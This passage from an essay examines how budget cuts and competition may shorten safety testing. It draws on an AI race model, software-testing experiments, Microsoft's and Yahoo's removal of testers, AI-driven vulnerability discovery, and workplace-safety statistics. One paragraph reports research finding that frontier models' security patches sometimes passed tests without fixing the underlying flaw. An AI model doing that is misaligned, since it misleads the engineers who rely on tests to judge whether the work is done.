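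A company with plenty of money may still test too little if it fears that a competitor will release first. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this mathematically for teams competing to create the first very powerful AI.

Each of n teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a number μ. Each team chooses a safety level s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins the race. Its AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Enmity between teams, e, ranges from 0, where a team doesn't mind who succeeds, to 1, where it regards a rival's success as being as bad as a disaster.

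If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, the best choice comes from balancing two small effects. Lowering safety by a tiny amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning in place of a rival is worth s × e, so the expected gain is ε × s × e/μ. But the team had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case it has added ε to the risk of disaster, at an expected cost of ε/n. The two effects are equal when

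s = μ/(e × n)

unless this comes to more than 1, in which case every team chooses complete safety. With μ and e both at 1, two teams each choose a safety level of one half, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams it is 80%. If enmity falls to 0.5, two teams choose complete safety and the risk disappears.

In this model, the race is more dangerous when the teams know more about it. For the same two teams with full enmity, the risk rises from 50% to 67% if each learns its own capability. AI developers now publish benchmark scores, so they may be closer to this version of the model than they were in 2013. Adding teams can increase the risk, but it can also reduce it when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal, because a weak team that takes chances is then less likely to win.

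The model does not include budgets. It predicts that a company will shorten testing when a rival is close to a release, even if the company's safety team has just hired more people. Heavy spending on AI might still shorten testing further, since a company that has committed more than $100 billion may care more about losing to a rival.

A commenter in *AI arms race*, a discussion page on the forum LessWrong, objected to the model's assumption that precautions only slow a team down, because AI must be safe in at least some respects to work in the real world. The objection is strong for ordinary software quality, because people will stop using a messaging app that loses their photos, but weaker for rare misuse that mostly harms people who aren't customers. Competition might therefore protect QA while reducing tests for dangerous abilities.

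### Which tests would go first

Together, these theories suggest which tests a company under pressure would cut first. Slow tests are at risk because they are still running when the launch date arrives, and the benefit of finishing them may come long afterwards. A team can cut an open-ended test from four weeks to one and still report that it ran the test. Staff put work that managers reward ahead of tests whose value is hard to measure. Tests that no law requires are easier to drop because skipping them brings no fine and gives regulators no reason to block the release.

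A search for unforeseen dangerous abilities has all four features. For the AI reply button, a specialist might spend a month finding out what the underlying model can be made to do. Regression tests are at the other extreme, because they run quickly and a failure blocks the build. Manual checks on old phones fall in between. They are slow but follow a fixed list, so a company would probably try to automate them before dropping them.

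Legal requirements may do more to ensure that a review happens than to ensure that it is thorough. If a regulator checks only that a company completed an assessment, Holmstrom and Milgrom's reasoning predicts that the company will focus more on completing it than on doing it thoroughly. The same could happen with published totals. Google reports how many red-teaming exercises its staff complete, which gives it a reason to keep the number up, but each exercise could become shorter.

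The prediction that companies under budget pressure will cut long, exploratory tests before quick, measurable ones is a deduction, and real companies will sometimes depart from it. A senior manager may protect an open-ended project, or a recent scandal may stop a company from cutting one kind of test. The prediction would fail if companies under pressure regularly did the reverse.

### Observations that would tell the theories apart

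The view that cuts remove waste is the easiest to test. A company can plant flaws in its software before and after a cut and count how many its testers catch. If they catch as many after the cut, it probably removed duplicate work. The planted flaws would have to include unfamiliar kinds, though, or the exercise would favour automated checks designed to find familiar ones.

The other theories differ mainly in when testing weakens and what sets it off.

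| Theory | What a company's records should show if it is right |
|---|---|
| Slack as protection | Routine results hold up after a cut, and failures cluster when something unexpected happens or several launches coincide |
| Effort follows rewards | Testing changes when pay or targets change, even if staff numbers and deadlines stay the same |
| Drift toward the limit | Several departments make small savings over time, each relying on checks that others have also weakened |
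| Delayed cost of cutting prevention | Output rises first, then failures increase months or years later, even in quiet periods |
| Racing | Testing windows shorten when a rival nears a release, including at companies with growing test budgets |

More than one of these patterns could appear at once. A layoff might remove slack, leave testing to developers who have launch targets, and start a slow decline in the test suite. Comparisons can help separate the patterns. If two teams lose the same share of their testers but only one has its pay tied to launch dates, a larger drop in that team's testing would suggest that rewards are a cause. If a company's testing windows shorten only for products with a close competitor, racing is a better explanation than a general shortage of money. Most of this evidence is in internal test logs, staffing records and pay rules. Outsiders can usually see release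 dates and some published test results, so racing is the easiest of the five patterns for them to look for.

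## Experiments and company cases in software testing

Companies rarely publish their test records, but researchers can hurry some people through a testing task, let others take their time, and count the faults each group finds. In these studies, people usually get more done per hour under moderate time pressure, though often with some loss of quality. Companies that have removed their testers provide longer-term evidence, but they changed so much else at the same time that the effect of losing the testers is hard to isolate.

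### Testing against the clock

Mäntylä, Petersen and colleagues (2014), in *Time Pressure*, ran an experiment that comes close to ordinary QA work. Fifty-four students on a software engineering course in Finland volunteered to read the requirements for a piece of software, list the defects they found, and design tests for the finished product. A defect might be, for example, that the requirements for a cash machine leave out what happens when it runs out of money. One group worked under time pressure in the first session and the other in the second. The two sessions produced 97 sets of results.

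The researchers created time pressure by rewarding speed. Students earned extra course credit for good work, and in the hurried sessions the researchers multiplied their performance points by 1.8 if they finished in five minutes, by 1 if they took 45, and by 0.2 if they took 85. The stakes were low, since this credit made up 3.6% of the course total.

| Average per student | Under pressure | Without pressure |
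|---|---|---|
| Defects found | 4.32 | 4.77 |
| Defects found per hour | 5.90 | 4.32 |
| Test design score | 23.61 | 23.50 |
| Test design score per hour | 32.51 | 22.74 |

Students under pressure found 37% more defects per hour and scored 43% more test design points per hour, and both differences are very unlikely to be due to chance. However, they found 9% fewer defects in total. That difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.34), but the experiment was too small to rule out a real loss. The 95% confidence interval runs from a drop of about 0.6 standard deviations, a medium-sized effect, to a rise of 0.2. Students who spent longer tended to find more defects, and Mäntylä and colleagues think pressure lowered the total only because students spent less time on the work.

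Moderate pressure can raise efficiency because it makes people concentrate on what matters. Kuutila, Mäntylä and colleagues (2019), in *Time Pressure in Software Engineering*, give the example of engineers who stop polishing their work more than anyone reasonably expects. They also describe the Yerkes–Dodson law, an old idea from psychology that performance improves with pressure up to a point and then declines. But some of the hourly gain may occur because testers find the easiest defects first, which gives those who stop early a better hourly rate than those who keep looking for the hard ones. That can't fully explain the test design results, because the hurried students matched the others' total score in less time.

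Even if taken at face value, the gain would make up for only a modest cut in testing time. According to the detection formula, testers who find flaws 37% faster could find as many in 27% less time, so eight weeks of testing could be cut to just under six. To make up for a cut from eight weeks to one, they would have to find flaws eight times as fast.

Pressure may also be harder on beginners. Among students with more work experience in software, those under pressure found slightly more defects than those without it (4.8 compared with 4.2). Among less experienced students, those under pressure found fewer (4.1 compared with 5.1). This contrast is not statistically significant by the usual standard (p = 0.08), but studies of accountants, golfers and chess players suggest the same pattern. If the pattern is real, it matters for red-teaming, because many of the practitioners Ren and colleagues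 interviewed were new to the work.

Other research is less favourable to deadlines. Kuutila and colleagues reviewed 102 papers and found that most of the high-quality studies reported higher productivity but lower quality under time pressure. Researchers noticed the effects most often in quality assurance. The review excluded papers that mentioned time pressure only to explain a surprising result afterwards, which should reduce the influence of hindsight on its findings. It also found that time pressure usually starts with a mistaken cost estimate. Most of this literature is therefore about late projects, and its results may not apply to a company that deliberately moves testers to other work.

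*Impact of Budget and Schedule Pressure on Software Development Cycle Time* (Nan and Harter, 2009) comes closer to the question of reallocation because it covers tight budgets as well as tight deadlines. Using data from a software consulting company, it reported a U-shaped effect, in which projects under moderate pressure took less time and total effort than projects under very little or a great deal of pressure. An earlier paper, *The Impact of Schedule Pressure on Software Development* (Nan, Harter and Thomas, 2003), found the same curve for deadlines and no significant effect on software quality. However, nobody assigned pressure to these projects at random. Managers may have reduced a project's scope or changed its staff when it came under pressure, and either could affect the results.

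### What short experiments leave out

Mäntylä and colleagues counted defects without rating their severity, so the averages would not show whether the hurried students missed more of the dangerous ones. The researchers also knew most of the defects in advance, because an earlier experiment had used the same requirements. This makes the task quite different from an open-ended search for what a new AI model might be able to do. They recommend time pressure for straightforward work where quantity counts, such as finding as many defects as possible, but advise against it for complex work where only the best quality will do, such as programming an encryption algorithm. Searching for dangerous abilities is probably complex work of this kind.

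Later experiments have also relied on students. *A controlled experiment on time pressure and confirmation bias*, which examined whether testers mostly look for evidence that software works, used 42 graduate students as participants. *Effect of time-pressure on perceived and actual performance in functional software testing* used 87. Students can show whether pressure changes how people work on a well-defined task, but they have little to lose, whereas a professional who misses a deadline may lose a promotion.

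*The Effects of Time Pressure on Quality in Software Development* (Austin, 2001) presents a mathematical model of developers who care about quality but may take shortcuts if they expect a missed deadline to damage their careers. Managers often try to prevent this by adding spare time to their estimates. Austin shows that the extra time does not always preserve quality, so a longer testing window may not fully solve the problem.

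The biggest limitation of the laboratory experiments may be that participants can't change the testing process. The students all had the same task and couldn't decide to skip half of it. When Mozilla moved Firefox to rapid releases, it narrowed its regression testing, hired contractors, and relied less on its large community of volunteer testers, according to earlier research that Mäntylä and colleagues cite. How a company responds to a short testing period may affect quality more than how fast individual testers work.

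### Microsoft and Yahoo without dedicated testers

In 2014 Microsoft began removing dedicated testers from many of its teams and giving much of their work to developers. An engineer's account in The Pragmatic Engineer's *How Microsoft does Quality Assurance (QA)* helps explain why this appealed to people inside the company. A tester would find a bug in the engineer's code and send it back the next day, and the two would repeat this many times. The team's testers had also spent months building a system to test how the parts of the product worked together, and after experienced developers joined them, it was running in two weeks. On a team like this, merging the two jobs could plausibly increase testing capacity even with fewer testers.

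Critics of the change often cite a Windows 10 update that Microsoft released on 2 October 2018. The company paused it within days because users reported that it had deleted their files. Microsoft later published an explanation that shows where the checks failed.

Windows lets people move a folder such as Documents to another drive. Microsoft's *Updated version of Windows 10 October 2018 Update released to Windows Insiders* (2018) explains that some users had done this but left their existing files in the old location. After the previous update, in April, users with redirected folders had complained of extra, empty copies, so Microsoft wrote code to delete them. According to the company's account, quoted in BetaNews' *Microsoft fixes Windows 10 October 2018 Update data deletion issues*, this code, together with another change to the update, deleted the old folders and their contents. A regression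 test with a redirected folder and a file left in the old location would probably have caught the fault, if someone had thought to test that combination.

Microsoft gives early versions of Windows to volunteers from the public, known as Windows Insiders, and some of them had reported the deletions. Few users seemed to have the problem, so nobody flagged the reports, according to Fortune's *Problems with Windows 10 update* (2018). Microsoft then changed its feedback system so that volunteers could mark how severe a problem was.

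The main failure was in sorting the reports. A dedicated tester who lost a folder of documents might have gone to the developer responsible and insisted on a fix, whereas a volunteer's report had to compete with many trivial ones. Losing testers could plausibly have caused harm in this way, but the evidence doesn't establish that it did. Four years had passed since Microsoft started removing the role, and by then it was also releasing major updates twice a year and relying on volunteers for feedback.

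Yahoo made small changes to its development process in 2013, and by early 2015 its engineers no longer handed their code to a separate QA team. *Yahoo’s Engineers Move to Coding Without a Net* (Perry, 2015) reports that Amotz Maimon, the chief architect, and Jay Rossiter, a senior vice president, said this led to fewer errors and much faster development. *No More QA*, Perry's shorter notice about the change, quotes their argument that people who check things by hand "add so much human error into the chain".

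At the same time, Yahoo switched from releasing code in large batches to continuous delivery, in which engineers release each small change as soon as it is ready. A fault in a small change is easier to trace and undo, so errors might have fallen even if Yahoo had kept its testers. TechBeacon's *The future of software testing* adds that companies like Yahoo have got rid of the tester's role but still need somebody to test.

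Errors may not have fallen at all. According to the trade magazine CIOReview, companies with traditional QA departments object that a company that removes its testers will find fewer defects whether or not fewer exist. Failures that users experience would be a better measure than defects that staff record. The executives who claimed that errors fell also had a stake in the programme's success.

The type of product probably matters as much as who tests it, because fast releases with little testing beforehand are much safer when the company can undo the damage. Yahoo ran most of its software on its own servers, so it could reverse a bad change for everyone at once. Microsoft could stop distributing its update, but that did not bring back the files the update had already deleted from people's computers.

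### AI tools as extra testing capacity

Spending on AI can also pay for more testing. On 13 October 2026, Microsoft released fixes for more than 1,400 security flaws (Krebs, 2026, *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws*). It had fixed nearly 1,000 in September, about ten times the normal monthly number. In all of 2020, the previous record year, it fixed 1,261. Microsoft credits large language models for the number of flaws discovered.

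According to Microsoft's *A note on this month's Patch Tuesday* (2026), the company's own staff found a greater share of the flaws patched in May than in earlier months. They found many of them with AI, including a new scanning system that combines several models. The models found more problems in code that Microsoft had already studied closely, mostly of well-understood types. This fits the expectation that automation will do best on familiar kinds of flaw, but these were still real flaws that people had missed.

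Microsoft achieved these totals after cutting thousands of jobs, many of them held by software engineers. The cuts evidently did not stop it from doing far more of this kind of testing than before. But the totals don't show what happened to its other checks, and a system that looks for ways to break into Windows might overlook an update that deletes a user's documents. Most of the fixes were also for products that customers already used, so they show what earlier testing missed, not how thoroughly Microsoft now tests a product before launch.

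AI can produce stronger evidence that software works than an ordinary test can. Fuzzing, a common automated method, feeds a program huge numbers of varied inputs to see whether any crashes it, but even a very long run tries only a sample of the possible inputs. Formal verification uses mathematics to prove that a program behaves correctly for every input within stated limits. It has historically required years of expert work, which made it impractical for most software.

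Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how the AI developer and its partner, Theorem, used the model Claude to write formal proofs for 123 open-source libraries, collections of code that other programs reuse. Claude also found bugs that had gone undetected for years. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs show that 239 test programs will finish without crashing, misusing memory or failing one of their built-in checks. The proofs apply only to inputs smaller than 64 megabytes and to a mathematical model of one type of processor running Linux.

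Few companies could have afforded this testing before, and it does not depend on a tester guessing the right input. But a program can do the wrong thing without crashing. The AI reply button could send a private message to the wrong person and still satisfy this kind of proof. Someone would have to state precisely what the button should do before Claude could prove that it does so.

### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

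A flaw remains dangerous until somebody confirms it, fixes it and gets the fix to users. AI now finds flaws so quickly that these steps are the main constraint in some projects. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that the company's models found more than 29,000 possible flaws in important software over six months, but people reviewed only about 6,000. At about 1,000 a month, reviewing the other 23,000 would take nearly two years even if the models found nothing new.

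By early November, Anthropic's public list of the models' findings had grown to 37,966, of which it marked just 217 as fixed, according to *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) by the security company VulnCheck. VulnCheck counted nearly 12,000 new findings since September and only 15 new fixes. Some reports also create work without improving security. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, decided that 19 of 34 published reports did not describe vulnerabilities.

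The ratio of fixes to findings makes the programme look less useful than it is. Project Glasswing, the Anthropic programme behind the list, also gives companies such as Microsoft and Cisco access to its models. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German analysis of the dispute, points out that the list leaves out flaws that these partners find and fix in their own software. Many of the listed findings are also still waiting for review, and volunteers can't fix flaws that nobody has reported to them. The figures are good evidence of a shortage of reviewers, but weaker evidence that maintainers ignore the reports they receive.

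Microsoft has much more money and staff for repairs than a volunteer project, and its record totals show that it can fix many flaws. Krebs notes that security teams at its corporate customers often have to test each update themselves to make sure it doesn't break other software. After an earlier batch of 570 fixes, Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches a Record 570 Security Flaws* (2026) suggested that ordinary users might wait a few days, because updates can make a system unstable and a very large batch probably raises the risk. More security testing can therefore increase the need for regression testing.

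AI may eventually relieve this shortage by writing the repairs too. Krebs presumes that AI already wrote many of Microsoft's repairs. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked two leading models of mid-2026, ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, to repair six serious and complicated flaws. They counted a repair as successful only if it closed every known route of attack and did not wrongly change how the program behaved. Few repairs met that standard. The models often closed only some routes of attack, or added code that passed the tests without removing the underlying cause.

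Both models have since been replaced by stronger ones, and the researchers chose hard cases, so the results probably understate what AI can now do with routine repairs. The results still show why passing a test suite is not enough to approve an AI-written fix. Mierczuk and colleagues recommend oversight by skilled engineers who know the code. A company that buys AI tools to find flaws and lays off those engineers could end up with a longer list of known problems and fewer people able to tell whether a repair has worked.

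## Statistical studies of financial pressure and safety

Statistical studies can follow hundreds of companies for years and count real accidents, injuries and recalls, whereas laboratory experiments on time pressure last a few hours and put little at stake. Most of the statistical studies find that safety gets worse, often by 5% to 15%, when a company is short of money or close to missing a profit target. They mainly cover aircraft, factories and mines, and they measure harm rather than how much checking a company did beforehand.

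### Companies short of money

Airlines are useful for studying whether money affects safety because serious accidents are hard to hide. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, followed 35 large US airlines from 1957 to 1986. She compared each airline's accidents with its operating margin (the share of revenue left after operating costs) in the previous year, because an accident can reduce profit in the year it happens. She also allowed for the number and length of flights, the airline's experience, its foreign and Alaskan routes, and changes in safety across the industry.

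In Rose's data, a profit margin 7.6 percentage points higher (one standard deviation) was associated with 7.4% fewer accidents. At the average accident rate of the early 1980s, that would mean 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of about 15% to a rise of just under 1%. But the link was stronger and more certain when Rose compared each airline only with itself in other years. This makes it less likely that the link is explained by some airlines having managers who were good at both profit and safety.

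Smaller airlines accounted for most of the effect. Rose found no clear effect at the six largest, though her results were consistent with anything from 15% fewer accidents to 15% more for the same change in margin. She also studied incidents, hazards that stop short of an accident. When margins rose by one point, small airlines reported 4% to 8% fewer incidents, while large airlines reported slightly more. Large airlines may have become more willing to report incidents as their profits rose, so the increase doesn't show that they became less safe. Rose suggests that the effect may differ by size because large airlines find it easier to raise money or because regulators watch them more closely.

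Recalls bear more directly on product testing than accidents or injuries do. Kini, Shenoy and Subramaniam (2017), in *Impact of Financial Leverage on the Incidence and Severity of Product Failures*, found that companies with more debt, or a higher risk of financial distress, were more likely to recall a product, and that their recalls were more frequent and more severe. The study used two events that reduced cash flow across whole industries, which makes it less likely that bad products caused the financial trouble.

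Managers decide when to recall products, so recall counts are an unreliable measure of defects. Carrier Management (2022) described a study by Ball and Mills of 584 voluntary recalls by 125 consumer-products companies between 1992 and 2016. Recalls were 77% more likely in roughly the first three years of a chief executive's tenure. Ball argued that loose regulation lets executives time recalls to avoid blame. Some of these recalls may therefore reflect a new chief executive dealing with old problems rather than a fall in quality. In a review of marketing research, Astvansh, Antia and Tellis (2024) add that other businesses in the product's market can also cause recalls.

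Debt may harm safety mainly when creditors can enforce repayment. *Debt enforcement, financial leverage, and product failures*, which compares China with the United States, reports that indebted companies invest more and have fewer product failures where enforcement is weak, while distressed companies invest too little and have more failures where it is strict. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) found that workplace safety worsened when companies broke the terms of their loans and lenders pressed them to cut costs.

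### How researchers try to isolate the effect of money

Indebted companies might have more injuries even if a shortage of money doesn't cause them. Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, list four other possible explanations. Heavy machinery is dangerous and also makes good security for a loan. Bad managers may lose money and neglect safety. Fast-growing companies use up cash while employing many inexperienced workers. Finally, injuries are expensive, so they may cause the shortage of money.

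Cohn and Wardlaw used government injury records to study how a company's finances affect workplace injuries. They couldn't randomly give extra money to one of two identical companies and compare injuries afterwards, so they looked in the records for the closest substitutes for that experiment. Their main sample covered 25,380 workplaces belonging to 2,251 companies between 2002 and 2009.

Cohn and Wardlaw first compared each workplace with itself in different years, which rules out the effects of anything that stays the same, such as a factory's basic technology. They also removed changes that affected a whole industry or state in a given year. A one-standard-deviation increase in a company's debt, equal to about 22% of its assets, was associated with 5.6% more injuries the following year. Injuries were related to earlier debt but not to later debt, which makes it less likely that the injuries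 caused the borrowing. Companies with more cash had fewer injuries in the simple comparison, but the link disappeared when Cohn and Wardlaw compared workplaces only with themselves. They did not consider this first stage strong evidence of cause and effect.

Cohn and Wardlaw then studied events that changed some companies' cash flow for reasons unrelated to safety. In 2004 the US government let companies bring foreign profits home at a one-time tax rate of 5.25% instead of 35%, which gave companies with foreign profits more cash. Cohn and Wardlaw matched workplaces at these companies with similar workplaces at companies without foreign profits and compared how their injury rates changed.

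Suppose injuries fell from 4.0 to 3.6 per 100 workers at the companies that gained cash, and from 4.0 to 3.8 at the others. The drop of 0.2 at the other companies shows how much injuries fell without the extra cash, perhaps because equipment got better everywhere. Only the additional drop of 0.2 at the companies that gained cash would count as an effect of the money. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the tax cut. Researchers can partly check this assumption by seeing whether the groups were changing in step before the tax cut, and they were.

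Cohn and Wardlaw studied two other events in a similar way. The table gives their estimates of the effect of a change in yearly cash flow equal to 14.6% of a company's assets, which is one standard deviation in their data.

| Event | Who gained or lost cash | Estimated effect on injuries | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax cut, 2004 | Companies with foreign profits gained | 8.7% fewer | Less certain when the matched workplaces come from the same industry |
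| Credit crisis, 2007–08 | Companies with a lot of debt due lost | 11.9% more | The two groups had different injury trends beforehand |
| Oil price changes, 2002–09 | Oil producers gained when prices rose; the study counted injuries at their other businesses | 8.4% fewer when cash rises | Only 150 workplaces at 19 companies |

These percentages make the effects sound larger than those Cohn and Wardlaw observed. The foreign profits came to about 4% of assets, and injuries fell by only about 2.4%, a figure Cohn and Wardlaw scaled up. Their rounded figures for the credit crisis also give an effect closer to 9% than 11.9%.

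Together, the three comparisons are fairly strong evidence that money affects safety, though none would be convincing alone. The events hit mostly different companies, and the effects were all in the same direction. Bad management could explain one of the results, but to explain all three it would have to coincide with foreign profits, debt repayment dates and the oil price.

Cohn and Wardlaw cite a contrary finding from Filer and Golbe (2003), who found fewer safety violations at companies with more debt. That study used a small sample and counted violations that inspectors found, a measure that can miss cuts that raise the risk of injury without breaking a rule.

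### Companies close to a profit target

Profitable companies can also come under pressure, because investors expect them to meet stock analysts' earnings forecasts. *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017), Caskey and Ozel's summary of their own research, gives the example of eBay, whose shares fell 22% when it missed a quarterly forecast by one cent a share.

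*Earnings expectations and employee safety* (Caskey and Ozel, 2017) compared companies that met or narrowly beat an earnings forecast with companies that missed it or beat it comfortably. The study covered 868 companies from 2002 to 2011 and counted a margin of up to two cents a share as narrow, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Unearthing the Negative Consequences of Managing to Quarterly Earnings*. Injury rates were 5% to 15% higher in the first group, with a central estimate of about 12%. The median rate in that group was 4.24 injuries per 100 employees, compared with 3.69 among the other companies.

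Caskey and Ozel looked for possible causes of the extra injuries. Among companies that just met forecasts, injuries were more frequent where discretionary spending had fallen unusually far and where each employee produced more. The first pattern suggests cuts to training or supervision, and the second suggests that people worked faster or longer. But companies don't publish what they spend on safety, so the spending measure includes many other things and can't show that managers cut safety in particular.

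Another weakness of the comparison is that nobody assigned companies to the group under pressure. Managers willing to cut spending to meet a forecast may be careless about safety in general, which would exaggerate the effect of the forecast. But the study also counts companies that missed their forecasts by a cent as under less pressure, though they may have cut spending just as hard, and that would make the effect look too small.

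The link between financial pressure and safety was weaker in highly unionised industries, in states where injuries raise a company's insurance costs more, and at companies with many government contracts. All three conditions give managers a reason to consider safety while pursuing a financial target. This fits the prediction that companies under pressure will cut legally required checks last.

Research on airlines also links safety to profit targets. According to BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines' profitability and their accident rates*, Madsen studied 133 US airlines from 1990 to 2007 and found that accidents were most likely when profitability was close to its goal. The likelihood of an accident fell by 7% for every 10% that an airline's results differed from the goal, in either direction. This seems to conflict with Rose, whose results imply that the least profitable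 airlines have the most accidents. But Rose assumed that accidents rise or fall steadily with profit, so that analysis could not have detected a peak in the middle.

Close attention from investors is not harmful in itself. *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* (2021) found that companies followed by more analysts had fewer injuries, and that their managers were more likely to discuss safety on earnings calls. Analysts may discourage neglect by asking questions, even while their forecasts encourage managers to cut corners.

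### Why injuries fell after private-equity buyouts

In a private-equity buyout, an investment firm buys a company, usually with a lot of borrowed money. *Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety* (Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw, 2020) found that injuries fell after buyouts, which suggests that debt and cost-cutting do not always make workplaces more dangerous. The study followed 395 workplaces at companies that left the stock market through buyouts between 1997 and 2007, and compared them with workplaces of similar size in the same industries.

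Injuries fell by 11% to 15% relative to the comparison group. The improvement appeared in the second year and lasted until at least the fourth. Under-reporting probably doesn't explain it, because surprise government inspections also found fewer violations, and the chance of a serious violation fell by more than a fifth. However, investment firms don't choose companies at random, and they may buy companies that were about to improve anyway.

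This result is consistent with the findings on debt. Injuries fell less where the buyout added more debt, which suggests that borrowing still did some harm but other changes outweighed it. Executives told Cohn and colleagues that the new owners collected more information about operations and monitored them more closely. One former private-equity executive said that owners sometimes planned for lower earnings in the first two years, which a publicly traded company could not easily do.

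Injuries fell more at companies that many analysts had followed, and did not fall at companies that had already been private. Relief from quarterly forecasts may therefore explain part of the decline. In a 2018 draft, Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw linked the decline to relief from short-term market pressure. By 2020 they called such conclusions speculative, since companies with many analysts also tend to be large.

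Gilje and Wittry (2021), in *Is Public Equity Deadly?*, studied ownership changes in the other direction, using data on 4,257 US coal mines. When a mine became part of a publicly traded company, output per hour rose by 13%. Violations involving unlikely accidents rose by nearly 57%, and deaths also rose sharply, but violations involving the most likely accidents did not. These changes occurred only in years when coal prices were falling, which is when managers were under the most pressure to show results. Ownership was not randomly assigned here either, though Gilje and Wittry found no sign that safety was already getting worse before the sale.

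Coal mining is very different from software, but the pattern resembles the one expected in software testing, where companies would cut searches for rare dangers before routine checks.

In the buyout study, employment at the average workplace fell by 13%, yet injuries declined. Workplaces with low injury rates lost proportionally more staff, probably because the owners mainly cut office jobs. At the retailer Garden Ridge Pottery, for example, administrative staff fell from 350 to 60. Injuries declined less at workplaces that cut jobs than at those that did not, but the study's 2018 draft reported no such relationship, so the finding may be fragile.

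There seem to be no sound statistical studies of whether layoffs lead to more recalls or software faults. The buyout results suggest that such a study would have to record which jobs a company cut, because a count of total layoffs could easily miss the difference between losing administrators and losing the people who check the product.

### Do the findings apply to rich companies?

Cohn and Wardlaw's findings concern companies that would like to spend more on safety but can't readily raise the cash. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft are not in that position. Even Amazon's negative free cash flow comes from data centres it chose to build. Oracle has less cash to spare and is a closer match. The other three may be more comparable to the largest airlines in Rose's study, but the results for those airlines are too uncertain to show whether profit affects safety.

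The oil price study depends on companies moving money from a profitable oil business to factories that have nothing to do with oil. If workplaces become safer when their parent company has more cash to share, they could become more dangerous when it takes cash away to fund something else. Of these studies, it comes closest to examining reallocation, but it covers only 19 companies, and they were sharing a windfall rather than deliberately shifting resources to a favoured project.

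Safety can also fall when a company is earning more, if its time becomes more valuable. *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety* (Charles, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) studied US metal mines when world metal prices changed. Higher prices substantially increased injuries and safety violations, even though the mines were earning more. Injuries fell when a mine received extra cash but its output did not become more valuable.

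When metal prices rise, a mine loses more revenue for each hour it spends on safety instead of production. AI companies may face a similar choice. If a month's delay to a model loses far more revenue than it did two years ago, managers have a stronger reason to shorten testing, even if the company has plenty of cash. Spending more on testers would not remove that incentive. The comparison is imperfect because metal prices fall again and a mine can catch up on maintenance later, but a company can't do pre-release testing after a launch.

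Caskey and Ozel's study is the closest match to the present shift toward AI. It covers companies that could afford to spend more but had a forecast to meet. Technology companies that cut payroll to protect profit while depreciation rises are in much the same position. The study supports a cautious expectation that testing will suffer most when a company is close to missing its forecast, rather than decline steadily as AI spending grows. But it links financial targets to injuries without data on whether companies had cut safety checks, so the same result in software would not show whether fewer tests caused the extra failures.

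A similar study of AI companies probably could not detect an effect of the usual size. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 10% difference in failure rates at the standard significance level, researchers would need about 3,500 independent failures, divided between companies under financial pressure and others. Rose's study covered fewer than 1,000 accidents over 30 years of flying. Ordinary software bugs are common enough for such a study, but companies would have to release their records. Serious failures of advanced AI models are much rarer, and only a handful of companies build those models.

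## What accident investigations found about cost-cutting

After a disaster, official investigators can often find out whether a company cut its safety checks, because they see budgets, emails and inspection records that companies normally keep private. In three major cases, they documented both pressure to save money and weaknesses in safety checks. They found it much harder to show that the savings had caused the accidents.

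| Step | Columbia, 2003 | Texas City, 2005 | Boeing 737 MAX, 2018–19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure to save money or time | Documented | Documented | Documented |
| Savings weakened checks | Documented for inspections | Documented for training and for maintenance in general | Documented for hours of cockpit testing |
| Weaker checks led to the accident | Investigators called the inspection cuts unrelated and inferred a looser link to budgets | Documented for faulty instruments, inferred for training | Inferred |

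### The Space Shuttle Columbia

NASA's space shuttle Columbia broke up on 1 February 2003 as it returned to Earth, killing its seven astronauts. Insulating foam had fallen off the fuel tank 82 seconds after launch and made a hole in the heat shielding of the left wing. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) gave NASA's history, budgets and culture as much weight as the foam.

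The White House requested $4.1 billion for the Shuttle in the 1993 budget and $3.2 billion in the 2003 budget. The programme lost about 40% of its purchasing power over the decade, compared with 13% for NASA as a whole. The Shuttle workforce, including contractors, fell 42%, from 30,091 in 1993 to 17,462 in 2002.

Some of the money cut from the Shuttle went to the International Space Station. In 1994 the White House budget office insisted that NASA cover any overspending on the station from its human spaceflight budget, and the Shuttle was the only other large programme in that budget. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board lists transfers to the station totalling about $300 million from 1997 to 2000, or 2.5% of planned Shuttle spending in those years. Most of the steep cuts came earlier, so these transfers explain only a small part of the decline in Shuttle spending.

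Inspections fell more than spending or staffing did. In 1996 NASA handed much of the work of preparing the Shuttle to a private contractor, United Space Alliance, and reduced its own role in checking that work. Kennedy Space Center, the launch site, cut its mandatory government inspections by more than 80%. At Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the engines and fuel tank, government inspection points fell from 49,000 in 1990 to 13,700 in 2002. Contractors' own inspections there also fell, from 821,000 to 461,000.

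Nearly everyone the investigators interviewed at Kennedy said the remaining inspections were inadequate. For two years, staff had been asking for a final check of the main engines before installation, and managers kept refusing because they had too few people. But the list of required inspections included redundant ones and left out critical items, so NASA might have been able to inspect less without losing safety if it had chosen the inspections better.

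None of this explains why the foam came off or why it broke the wing. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, which reported the 80% cut, described the problems with quality assurance as unrelated to the accident, though it thought they could contribute to a future one.

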